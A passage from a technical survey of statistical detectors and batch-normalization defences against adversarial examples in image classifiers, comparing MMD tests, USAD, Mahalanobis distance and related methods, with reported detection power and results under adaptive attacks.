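where $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on the features just before the classifier's final layer, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. They call the result semantic-aware MMD. Although the kernel is learned, training adjusts only $a$ and the widths of the two Gaussian kernels. The features are those the classifier already computes.

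Gao and colleagues choose these three numbers to maximize the test's power. For large batches, power depends mainly on the ratio of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ to the standard deviation of its estimate, so they use gradient steps on part of the data to increase this ratio, then run the test on the rest. In their experiments, they tuned the kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images before testing on other images, so the size of the tested batch understates how much data the method needs. A defender with 50 suspicious queries would have to split them between tuning and testing.

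The last change allows for dependent data. Adversarial examples may not be independent of one another, for instance when an attacker makes several from the same photograph. Gao and colleagues measured a dependence score that was up to 14% higher for such images than for clean ones. When they compared two sets of dependent adversarial images from the same source, an ordinary MMD test found a difference in more than 5% of cases. They therefore replaced the shuffles with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights:

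$$W_t=e^{-1/l}\,W_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-e^{-2/l}}\;\eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. A large $l$ gives neighbouring inputs similar weights, which imitates dependence between them.

This change probably doesn't matter much for detection. A detector always compares queries with clean images, so it never has to compare two sets of adversarial images. False alarms would rise if the *clean* queries depended on one another, as video frames do. Gao and colleagues also set $l$ to 0.2, because this brought the false-alarm rate on clean images closest to 5%. At that value $e^{-1/l}$ is about 0.007, so neighbouring weights are almost independent and the test barely corrects for dependence. The wild bootstrap also lacks the permutation test's exact guarantee, because it is proven valid only in the limit of large samples.

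Even so, semantic-aware MMD, which uses the new kernel, had the highest power of all the tests compared under all six attacks, with sets of 500 images and a budget of 8/255. It remained the best when Gao and colleagues mixed clean images into the set. Power fell when they kept the wild bootstrap but replaced the classifier's features with pixels or separately learned features, which suggests that the classifier's features account for much of the gain.

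Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that used PGD to raise the classification loss and lower the test statistic at the same time. The test still detected the resulting images, and only 61% of them fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for ordinary PGD. They targeted a version of the kernel with fixed parameters, reasoning that the real kernel adapts to each new set of queries.

### Variance discrepancy and sensitivity to noise

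Semantic-aware MMD still needs many queries. Zhou and colleagues measured its power at 91% with 100 adversarial examples, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. They attribute the drop to MMD responding mainly to a shift in the features' mean, while attacks also change their spread. Uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection (USAD) uses two other statistics.

Variance discrepancy compares the two sets by their spread $V$ (1 minus the average similarity of two images):

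$$\mathrm{VD}=(V_{\text{reference}}-V_{\text{queries}})^2$$

The variance discrepancy uses two of the three averages that make up MMD, and each statistic can miss a change that the other shows clearly. Suppose the average similarity is 0.8 within the reference set, 0.6 within the queries and 0.69 between them. Then $\mathrm{MMD}^2=0.8+0.6-1.38=0.02$, which is close to zero although the spreads differ by 0.2. If the average similarity is instead 0.8 within each set and 0.6 between them, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.4 and the variance discrepancy is zero.

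The other statistic measures how strongly the features of each image react to random noise. Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial examples to lie close to a decision boundary, where small changes to the image have larger effects. For each image $x$ they make $K=200$ copies, add Gaussian noise $\delta_k$ with a standard deviation of 1/255 to every pixel value, and compute the features $f(x+\delta_k)$ of each copy. The covariance matrix of these features is

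$$\Sigma_x=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(x+\delta_k)-\bar f_x\big)\big(f(x+\delta_k)-\bar f_x\big)^\top$$

where $\bar f_x$ is their average. The matrix records how much each feature varies under noise and which features vary together. Every image now has its own matrix, and Zhou and colleagues apply the MMD formula to these matrices, with a kernel that measures how similar two matrices are. They call the result perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD).

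In a test with artificial two-dimensional points, PCD was zero when the queries were 0.5 from the decision boundary and rose to 1.64 when they were 0.02 from it. On real CIFAR-10 attacks, PCD also tended to have more power when the adversarial examples were closer to the boundary, although this comparison covers only four attacks.

To combine the two statistics, Zhou and colleagues put them in a vector $t=(\mathrm{VD},\mathrm{PCD})$ and compute

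$$T=t^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}t$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ describes how the two statistics vary, separately and together, when both sets are clean. If they vary independently, $T$ is the sum of their squares, each divided by its own variance. A value that would be ordinary for a noisy statistic therefore counts for less. If the two tend to rise together, the formula also avoids counting the same evidence twice.

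A permutation test on $T$ then sets the threshold. Zhou and colleagues keep $\hat\Sigma$ fixed during the shuffles and prove that the false-alarm rate stays at or below $\alpha$. The proof requires $\hat\Sigma$ to be independent of the images in the test, so a defender should estimate it from a separate set of clean images.

### Power on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives the power of several tests on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, under PGD with a budget of 4/255. Every query is an adversarial example. MMD-DUAL is an MMD test that combines two kernels.

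| Test | 10 queries | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic-aware MMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.756 | 0.832 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Variance discrepancy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Ten queries are enough for USAD to flag every batch, but variance discrepancy alone does equally well, so this experiment gives no reason to combine the two.

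The case for combining them is that a change in spread is a strong signal in some networks and a weak one in others. On a WideResNet-28 under the same budget and with 50 queries, variance discrepancy had a power of only 0.321 against PGD, while PCD reached 0.937 and USAD 0.959. On an ImageNet vision transformer (a network built without convolutional layers), the power of variance discrepancy against FGSM fell from 0.766 at 4/255 to 0.643 at 8/255, so the larger attack was harder to detect. PCD and USAD reached 1.000 at both budgets.

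Results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet were slightly lower. With 50 queries and a budget of 4/255, USAD had a power of 0.994 against PGD and 0.966 against FGSM, compared with 0.450 and 0.402 for semantic-aware MMD. At 1/255, USAD's power fell to 0.217 and 0.135. Zhou and colleagues made only 500 adversarial images per attack for ImageNet, so their 1,000 repeated tests reused the same images many times.

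Attacks with small budgets were also harder to detect on CIFAR-10. At 1/255, USAD detected AutoAttack with a power of 0.298, compared with 0.810 for FGSM. At 2/255, the benefit of combining the statistics is uncertain. One set of PGD experiments gives a power of 0.687 for variance discrepancy and 0.925 for USAD, while another, with 100 reference images, gives 0.777 and 0.779. Adding MMD as a third statistic lowered the power at 1/255 from 0.769 to 0.611. An extra statistic adds random variation, which lowers power when the statistic carries little information about the attack.

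Attackers often craft adversarial examples on their own network and send them to a different one. The test power of semantic-aware MMD against AutoAttack at 4/255 dropped from 0.995 to 0.387 when the images were crafted on a WideResNet-28 instead of the ResNet-18 that supplied the features. USAD's power stayed at 1.000 for all the source networks.

All these figures come from fairly weak attacks. Zhou and colleagues ran PGD and the other iterative attacks for five steps, with a step size of one fifth of the perturbation budget, whereas Gao and colleagues used up to 20 steps. The figures also cover only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. In real traffic some attacks would fail, and those may be harder to detect.

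USAD is also slower than the simpler tests because it passes 200 noisy copies of every image through the network. With 50 queries and 50 reference images, one USAD test took 0.132 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.772 seconds on ImageNet, compared with about 0.016 seconds for variance discrepancy alone. Zhou and colleagues found that 100 copies worked as well as 200, but using only 50 reduced the power of PCD with ten queries from about 0.50 to 0.35.

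### Windows that are mostly clean

An attacker who shares a service with ordinary users will rarely send every query in a window. Zhou and colleagues kept the window at 50 queries and the PGD budget at 4/255, and replaced a growing share of the adversarial examples with clean images. The table shows how often each test flagged the window.

| Test | 0% clean | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
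| Semantic-aware MMD | 0.828 | 0.620 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| MMD-DUAL | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.806 | 0.274 | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| PCD | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| Variance discrepancy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.060 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.038 |

Every query in the last column is clean, so the numbers are false-alarm rates, and all are close to the intended 5%. When 80% of the images are clean, each window contains ten adversarial examples. Variance discrepancy alone still flagged 77.8% of these windows. USAD flagged only 35.0% because it also includes PCD, which hardly did better than chance at this dilution. An operator who expects sparse attacks on this network would do better with variance discrepancy alone, although it is much easier to evade than USAD.

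Zhou and colleagues also worked out how the required batch size depends on the share $\eta$ of adversarial examples. To keep the probability of missing an attack below $\beta$, it is enough, up to constants, that

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\eta^2\Delta^2\;\gtrsim\;\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\beta$$

where $\Delta$ measures how strongly the attack changes the statistic. The fraction on the left acts as an effective sample size. Because $\eta$ enters as a square, halving the share of adversarial examples requires about four times as large an effective sample.

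Testing a longer window of queries helps only up to a point. With 100 reference images, going from 50 to 1,000 queries raises the effective sample size only from 33 to 91, and it can never exceed 100. To get past that limit, the defender has to enlarge the reference set too.

Experiments with a budget of 8/255 and 100 reference images fit this pattern. When 10% of the queries were adversarial, the power of USAD rose from 0.650 with 50 queries to 0.961 with 1,000. At 5% it rose from 0.150 to only 0.396, and at 2% it never exceeded 0.111. With a single adversarial example among 50 queries, USAD flagged 5.0% of windows, the rate expected on clean windows, so it effectively cannot detect an attacker who sends one image at a time into busy traffic.

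### Attacks that also target the test

Zhou and colleagues built an adaptive attack from PGD that raises the classification loss while lowering the statistic of the test it targets. They kept the rest of the setup the same, with a ResNet-18, a budget of 4/255 and no clean images in the window.

| Test under attack | 10 queries | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.546 | 0.614 |
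| PCD | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.882 | 0.914 |
| USAD | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Under the adaptive attack, the power of variance discrepancy fell from 1.000 to 0.186 with ten queries. It measures the spread of the whole batch as a single number, which the attack can apparently adjust without giving up much else. PCD held up better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an adversarial example cannot easily become stable under noise and still cross the decision boundary. USAD, which combines the two signals, fell to 0.818 with ten queries but reached 0.998 with 20. These results support combining the signals more strongly than the results without an adaptive attacker do, because an adaptive attacker has to suppress both at once.

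This attack is mild. It starts from the five-step PGD described above, and its objective is the sum of the classification losses minus the test statistic. The two terms are unweighted, so an attacker who cared more about evading the test could give the statistic more weight.

A second adaptive attack was more effective. It adds a penalty for detection to the CW attack and runs for 200 steps. When all 50 queries in a batch were adversarial, USAD detected 44.8% of batches and PCD 41.5%. PFD, a recent detector that judges images one at a time, detected no attacks of this kind.

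Part of the drop may come from the small size of the changes, which had an average $L_2$ norm of 0.072, about a third of the norm of a 1/255 change to every value of a CIFAR-10 image. Zhou and colleagues give no result for this attack without the evasion penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed. Either way, the near-perfect scores under five-step PGD don't extend to an attacker who optimizes for longer and makes smaller changes.

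### Harmless changes that raise alarms

A two-sample test detects differences, whatever their cause. Zhou and colleagues checked this using CIFAR-10 images as the reference set and clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten classes, as queries. Variance discrepancy flagged 9.75% of these windows and PCD flagged 7.77%, instead of the intended 5%. The guarantee on false alarms doesn't apply here because the clean queries come from a different distribution than the reference images.

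Zhou and colleagues suggest raising the threshold until the test tolerates such harmless differences. When they allowed alarms on only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 windows, variance discrepancy still detected 99.93% of PGD windows at 4/255, and PCD detected 99.57%. This is encouraging, but CIFAR-10.1 closely resembles CIFAR-10, and the PGD windows contained no clean images. Attacked images mixed with clean ones produce a much smaller difference, which a test with a higher threshold could miss.

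Everyday traffic can also change more than this, for example in its mix of classes. If one user uploads 50 pictures of the same dog, their features will be more alike than those of a reference set with ten classes, and variance discrepancy may flag the pictures. New cameras or bad weather could have similar effects. The operator therefore needs a reference set that matches current traffic, and has to update it without letting adversarial examples in.

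### Which inputs to reject

The operator can tell from a flagged window that the queries as a group differ from the reference set, but not which queries are adversarial or how many are. If 10 of 50 queries are adversarial, rejecting the whole window also rejects 40 legitimate ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the test as a monitor. After an alarm, the service could slow down requests from the source, apply a defence that needs more computation, or ask a person to look at the images.

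They also show how to rank the queries in a flagged window. The spread $V$ of the queries is a sum with one term per image, and the term for image $y_j$ is

$$v_j=\frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j)$$

An image's term is large when the image is unlike the others. If the window is wider than the reference set, the images with the largest terms contribute most to the alarm, and the operator could inspect them first. PCD allows a similar ranking. However, the guarantee on false alarms covers only the window as a whole, and an unusual but harmless photograph can also rank first.

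Grosse and colleagues tried to solve the same problem by adding an extra output class to the classifier and training it to put adversarial examples there. On MNIST, the classifier assigned 99.9% of FGSM examples with a budget of 0.28 to the new class, along with about 0.5% of clean digits. But detection depended on training with the right attack. A network trained only on FGSM examples detected fewer than 10% of those from the attack that alters a few selected pixels, and misclassified the rest.

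## Flagging a single input against stored statistics

A single-input detector compares one image's channel statistics with values stored from clean data. It doesn't need to collect a window of queries first, and each alarm applies to a particular image.

Detection is difficult mainly because clean images also differ from one another. Suppose the mean of a channel varies between clean images with a standard deviation of 0.82, and an attack raises it by 0.5, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Most attacked images would still be within the normal range. Combining many channels gives a clearer signal. If each of 100 independent channels shifts by 0.6 standard deviations, the sum of the standardized values moves by 60, while its standard deviation is 10. However, real channels are correlated, and summing them this way requires knowing in which direction an attack moves each one.

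### Filter statistics and a cascade of classifiers

Li and Li (2016) presented an early detector of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*. They first compared 50,000 clean ImageNet images with 4,000 adversarial ones as groups. They projected the features of one late layer onto principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the features vary along them. The adversarial images varied less than the clean ones along the first 500 to 700 directions and more along the last 1,000 to 1,500. An attack can therefore narrow the spread of features along some directions and widen it along others within the same layer, which may explain part of the disagreement between Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues.

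A classifier based on the last directions separated the two groups with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li abandoned it because these directions barely affect the network's output, so an attacker who knew about the detector could easily remove the traces.

The method treats each channel of a single image as a distribution, with one value per position. For every channel, it records the minimum, the maximum and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. It also projects the channel values at each position onto principal components, divides each projection by its standard deviation on clean images, and averages the absolute values over all positions. A layer with $K$ channels gives $6K$ numbers. Like a mean and standard deviation, these numbers describe the level and variation of a filter's response.

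The detector then goes through the convolutional layers in order. At each layer, a support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier, either accepts the image as clean or passes it to the next stage, which adds the statistics of the next layer. The detector flags an image as adversarial only if no stage accepts it. In early tests on the VGG-16 network, the first stage accepted more than 80% of clean images.

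The pass rates of the stages multiply. If each of five stages passes on 97% of the adversarial images it receives, $0.97^5$, or 86%, reach the end. If each also passes on half of the clean images it receives, only $0.5^5$, or 3%, become false alarms.

Li and Li trained the cascade on clean images and on adversarial ones from L-BFGS, an early attack that uses optimization to find a small change that makes the network misclassify an image. The cascade correctly labeled 83.4% of test images as clean or adversarial on AlexNet and 90.7% on VGG-16. The test set had 5,000 clean and 2,000 adversarial images, so labeling every image clean would have been 71% accurate.

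Without further training, the AlexNet cascade also recognized images from a very different attack with 97.3% accuracy. That attack uses an evolutionary algorithm to create patterns that mean nothing to people but that the network labels with high confidence. These patterns look nothing like photographs, and their statistics differ from those of normal images even in the first layer, so the result is little evidence that the detector would recognize another attack that makes small changes. Li and Li also obtained an AUROC above 90% for DeepFool, which looks for a small change that crosses the nearest decision boundary, but they retrained the detector for it.

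They also tried to recover the correct labels of detected images with a 3×3 averaging filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours. This partly cancels positive and negative changes to neighbouring pixels but preserves larger shapes. The share of images with the correct label among the network's top five rose from almost 0% to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% for the original images. A 5×5 filter reached only 68.0%, presumably because it also blurs useful detail. These attacks did not take the filter into account, but an attacker could include it when computing gradients because averaging is linear.

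Li and Li expected their detector to resist attacks because its statistics and cascade do not provide usable gradients, but Carlini and Wagner bypassed it in their 2017 study of ten detectors.

### Distance from the class averages

The Mahalanobis detector, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaces the cascade with a distance. It reduces each channel to its per-image mean, so a layer with $K$ channels gives a vector $f(x)$ of $K$ numbers. From the training images, the defender computes the average vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$. The defender also computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how much the channels vary around their class averages and which of them vary together. The squared distance of an image from class $c$ is

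$$d_c^2(x)=\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

and the layer's score is $M(x)=-\min_c d_c^2(x)$. A very negative score means that the image is far from every class.

Suppose a layer has two channels, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The average for cats is $(2,2)$ and the average for dogs is $(6,6)$. If an image deviates from a class average by $a$ in one channel and $b$ in the other, its squared distance is

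$$d^2=\frac{a^2+b^2-1.6\,ab}{0.36}$$

| Image | Channel means | Squared distance from cats | Squared distance from dogs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 1.11 | 10 | −1.11 |
| B | 3, 1 | 10 | 27.8 | −10 |

Both images differ from the cat average by 1 in each channel, so they are equally far from it by ordinary distance. But the two channels normally rise and fall together, a pattern that image A follows and image B breaks. The detector's distance accounts for this correlation. If the features were Gaussian, which real features may not be, 57% of clean cats would be at least as far from the average as A, but only 0.7% would be as far as B. A simpler "diagonal" version of the detector ignores the covariance between channels, so it gives both images a squared distance of 2.

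The full detector repeats the calculation at several layers and combines the scores as $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. If another layer gives squared distances of 2 for A and 6 for B, and the weights are 0.7 for the first layer and 0.3 for the other, the combined scores are $-1.4$ and $-8.8$. Before computing each score, the detector changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the score. In tests, this increased the gap between normal and unusual images.

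The class averages and covariances come from clean data alone, but Lee and colleagues learned the layer weights from a mixture of clean and adversarial images. The table shows the detector's AUROC, in percent, on a 34-layer ResNet, with layer weights learned either from the attack being detected or from FGSM only. BIM is an iterative version of FGSM.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, same attack | CIFAR-10, FGSM only | SVHN, same attack | SVHN, FGSM only |
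|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| BIM | 99.6 | 98.9 | 97.2 | 95.4 |
| DeepFool | 91.6 | 78.1 | 95.7 | 72.2 |
| CW | 95.8 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 86.7 |

The weights carried over well to BIM, which works much like FGSM, but poorly to DeepFool. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect should therefore look at the columns for FGSM only. All of these attacks target the classifier, not the detector.

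The class averages may not be necessary. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version without class information detected FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW about as well as the original. A single stored average per channel, which batch normalization already provides, might therefore be enough.

### Comparison with running means

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use these stored averages directly. For each channel, they subtract the running mean from the mean of the input:

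$$\mathrm{NMD}_c(x)=\mu_c(x)-\mu_{c,\text{run}}$$

The differences for all channels and layers form one vector. A single image is enough because each position in a channel responds to a different patch of the image, so the channel's mean already averages over many patches.

Dong and colleagues wanted to detect out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training data. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the average size of the differences from the stored statistics separated batches of four CIFAR-10 images from batches of four house-number images with an AUROC of 99.9%. For single images, they trained a small classifier on the vector of channel differences to learn which channels matter and how they vary together. It distinguished CIFAR-10 images from those of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, with an AUROC of 95.4%. The procedure took 7.5 milliseconds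 per image, compared with 6.7 for the network alone.

A version that compares standard deviations did about as well, at 95.3%, and both together reached 95.6%. Comparing standard deviations has a built-in offset for single images, because the running variance is a pooled variance. In the three-image example from the first section, the stored standard deviation would be 1.29, although each image's own is only 1. An ordinary image would therefore seem to have too little contrast. A trained classifier can learn to correct for this, but a detector that only flags large differences from the stored value cannot.

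Dong and colleagues did not test their method on adversarial examples. They showed that channel means carry enough information to recognize a picture from another dataset, which differs from the training images in content or style, whereas an adversarial example has to look the same as the original picture. The small classifier also needs examples of what it should detect. Dong and colleagues were able to train it on scrambled training images instead of real out-of-distribution images, with some loss of accuracy, but scrambling may not shift the channel means in the same direction as an attack.

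### One image as a batch of patches

A single image has no spread across a batch, so DisCoPatch, the detector by Caetano and colleagues, makes a batch from patches of the image. It cuts 64 random patches of 64×64 pixels from a 256×256 image and sends them through a network together. The batch normalization layers use the statistics of these patches instead of the running statistics. The network scores each patch, and the image's score is the average.

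This network is a discriminator, separate from the classifier that the detector protects, and it learns to distinguish real patches from artificial ones. A second network supplies the artificial patches by reconstructing real patches, which usually makes them blurry, and by generating new ones from random noise. Caetano and colleagues call the method "adversarial" because the two networks train against each other. They did not train it on adversarial examples in the sense used here.

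An experiment with whole images compared running statistics with those of the current batch. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for images of classes that resemble ImageNet's but are not in it.

| Statistics used for normalization | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Running statistics | 38.4 |
| Current batch, 1 image | 64.9 |
| Current batch, 16 images | 90.2 |
| Current batch, 64 images | 99.3 |
| Current batch, 256 images | 100.0 |

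The discriminator did worse than chance with running statistics, apparently because it had learned to rely on the current batch during training. However, every test batch contained either only normal images or only unusual ones, so a large batch gave the discriminator many chances to recognize the same difference. Cutting up one image guarantees that the whole batch comes from one source, without sorting images first.

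The patches don't replace a batch of different images, though. Together, 64 patches contain four times as many pixels as the image itself, so they overlap heavily. This may be why further patches hardly help. For images with corruptions such as blur or noise, the AUROC was 93.0% with 4 patches, 97.2% with 64 and 97.4% with 512. (The abstract gives 95.5% for this task.)

Replacing batch normalization with instance normalization lowered the AUROC for corrupted images from 97.2% to 86.2%. Instance normalization removes differences in brightness and contrast between patches that batch normalization keeps, so these differences probably carry part of the signal.

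DisCoPatch therefore shows that batch statistics can be useful for a single input, but not that they reveal attacks. The discriminator detects missing or excessive fine detail, and an adversarial change might add such detail. But Caetano and colleagues tested only unfamiliar and corrupted images, none of which were designed to deceive the discriminator, as an attacker's images could be.

### Recent detectors and attacks on their scores

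Several newer detectors measure how features change from layer to layer. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) stores a typical path through the layers for each class and flags an image whose path resembles none of them. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. Their detector checks for large reconstruction errors concentrated in a few layers, and for unusually large changes in the classifier's output when the image is slightly transformed.

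This method works very well against attacks that are not designed to evade the detector. On CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.85% for FGSM and 99.99% for AutoAttack. They then ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 on an objective that combined misclassification with a low detector score, and counted an attack as successful only if it achieved both. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the system withstood this attack on only 21% to 23% of the images the classifier originally labelled correctly.

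The attack worked even though its two aims conflicted, which makes an attack harder. For 99.8% of the images examined, the changes that best fooled the classifier pointed away from those that best lowered the reconstruction score.

When Yun and colleagues combined the detector with an adversarially trained classifier, the system withstood the attack on more than 93% of images. This figure counts flagged images as successes and excludes images that the classifier got wrong from the start, so it can't be compared with the 75% of the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard. Yun and colleagues note that they have not tried stronger attacks on the detector.

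In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors by running 80 steps of PGD against the detectors' own scores, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial examples that each detector accepted at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
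|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | 100.0 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Trained verifier | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |

The diagonal Mahalanobis detector is simpler than the one by Lee and colleagues, so its failure doesn't prove that the full version would fail as badly. But its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.55%, so nearly every adversarial example scored as more normal than a typical clean image. The defender could also flag images that are suspiciously close to a class average, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an ordinary distance instead.

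The verifier in the last row is a second classifier, trained on adversarial examples made to fool both it and the original classifier. It flags an image when it gives a low probability to the label the original classifier chose. Even so, more than half of the attacks got past it, and on CIFAR-10 a CW attack with an $L_2$ budget of 3.0 succeeded 95.6% of the time.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used activation statistics only when training the verifier, to create adversarial examples whose activations resembled those of clean images in the target class. This improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made it easier to bypass. Without the statistics, the share of PGD attacks that got past it on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. Leaving out training on attacks against the verifier had a much larger effect, letting 99.8% of the attacks through.

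## Normalizing with the statistics of the test batch

A defender can try to cancel the shift that an attack causes and classify the suspicious images instead of flagging them. The simplest way is to run batch normalization at test time as in training, so that each layer normalizes with the mean and variance of the test batch instead of its running statistics. Researchers call this adaptive batch normalization, and several groups have used it against random image corruptions.

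### What the new statistics cancel

The layer recomputes each channel's pooled mean and variance from the current batch. The filters, the learned scale and shift, and all the other weights stay the same, so the defender doesn't need to retrain the network.

Suppose an attack changes every value $z$ in a channel to $az+b$, with the same positive $a$ and the same $b$ for the whole batch. The pooled mean $\mu$ becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes $a\sigma$, so

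$$\frac{(az+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In the example from the first section, an attack that raised every value by 0.5 left the normalized values 0.39 too high. With batch statistics, the mean that the layer subtracts also rises, from 2 to 2.5, so the next layer receives the same normalized values as before the attack.

This works only if the images shift in the same direction by similar amounts. If the attack raises the values of image $b$ by $\delta_b$, the pooled mean rises by the average shift $\bar\delta$, and subtracting it leaves $\delta_b-\bar\delta$ in the image. If only one image in a batch of 128 shifts by 0.5, the pooled mean rises by 0.004, so 0.496 of the shift remains and the image's normalized values are still 0.38 too high. If half the images shift up by 0.5 and the other half down by 0.5, the mean doesn't change and nothing cancels. This could easily happen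 in a real attack, because images of different classes may need opposite changes in the same channel.

The batch mean also contains whatever the clean images have in common. If every picture shows a dog, the layer subtracts part of the response that identifies dogs. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that the method typically needs many test images with the same kind of shift, preferably from several classes. A compromise is a weighted average of the running and batch statistics, which *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) proposes as protection against attackers who place inputs in the batch.

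### Gains on five datasets

Awais and colleagues tested the replacement on networks with ordinary training, using batches of 128 images. The table shows percentage accuracy first with running statistics, then with batch statistics. The budgets apply to FGSM and BIM, while CW has its own settings.

| Dataset and budget | Clean | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.2 → 99.1 | 59.6 → 91.7 | 7.7 → 69.3 | 6.9 → 46.2 |
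| Fashion-MNIST, 0.06 | 93.7 → 93.6 | 41.7 → 73.8 | 1.5 → 32.4 | 2.2 → 25.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 92.1 → 87.2 | 48.3 → 67.3 | 23.1 → 46.7 | 23.7 → 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.02 | 68.9 → 58.7 | 20.2 → 31.3 | 7.3 → 18.6 | 8.8 → 29.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.008 | 62.7 → 63.5 | 12.5 → 29.2 | 4.0 → 18.0 | 3.4 → 21.0 |

Accuracy under attack rose in every case, and the results for PGD and BIM were almost the same. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100, but did not fall on ImageNet. The benefit depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-10 under BIM, accuracy rose from 29.1% to 55.1% for a ResNet-50, but only from 53.7% to 57.6% for VGG-16.

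Awais and colleagues take these gains as proof that inaccurate running statistics make networks vulnerable. They found a smaller gain after adversarial training, when the running statistics already include attacked images. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, batch statistics raised accuracy by a relative 102% after ordinary training and 31% after adversarial training. These relative figures exaggerate the difference if the adversarially trained network started with higher accuracy, as is likely.

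The gains may have another explanation. Awais and colleagues don't specify which statistics the network used while they computed the attacks. If it used running statistics, they tested the new normalization only against adversarial examples made for the old one.

### Replayed attacks

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient of a particular network. A researcher can run the attack on the ordinary network and then test the defended network on the resulting images, or run the attack with the new normalization in place. The two procedures can produce very different images.

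With running statistics, each layer only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, so an attack can benefit from shifting the whole batch in one direction. Batch statistics depend on the inputs, and as *Test-time Batch Normalization* (2022) explains, they let gradients pass between images. For a channel with $N$ values in the batch, the effect of input value $z_j$ on normalized value $\hat z_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \hat z_i}{\partial z_j}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbf 1[i=j]-\frac1N-\frac{\hat z_i\hat z_j}{N}\Big)$$

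where $\mathbf 1[i=j]$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. These effects add up to zero over all $j$, so raising every value by the same amount achieves nothing. An attack that uses this gradient looks for other changes. A replayed attack may have spent much of its budget on a common shift that the defence then removes.

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, measured how much the accuracy of a defence called dent depends on whether the attack is run against the defended network. Dent uses batch statistics and also adjusts the scale and shift of each batch normalization layer at test time to make the network's predictions more confident. AutoAttack with a budget of 1.5/255 reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 11.6% accuracy. Dent's accuracy was 82.5% on the same attacked images, but 21.2% when they ran AutoAttack on the defended network.

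They also tested the change of statistics alone, with AutoAttack running on the defended network. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Budget | Running statistics | Batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $L_\infty$, 1.5/255 | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary | $L_2$, 0.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Adversarial | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.8 | 41.8 |
| Adversarial | $L_2$, 0.5 | 47.3 | 44.1 |

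Normalizing with batch statistics improved results by at most 3 points and made the adversarially trained network worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that this network may already store suitable statistics for attacked images, so new estimates would only add noise.

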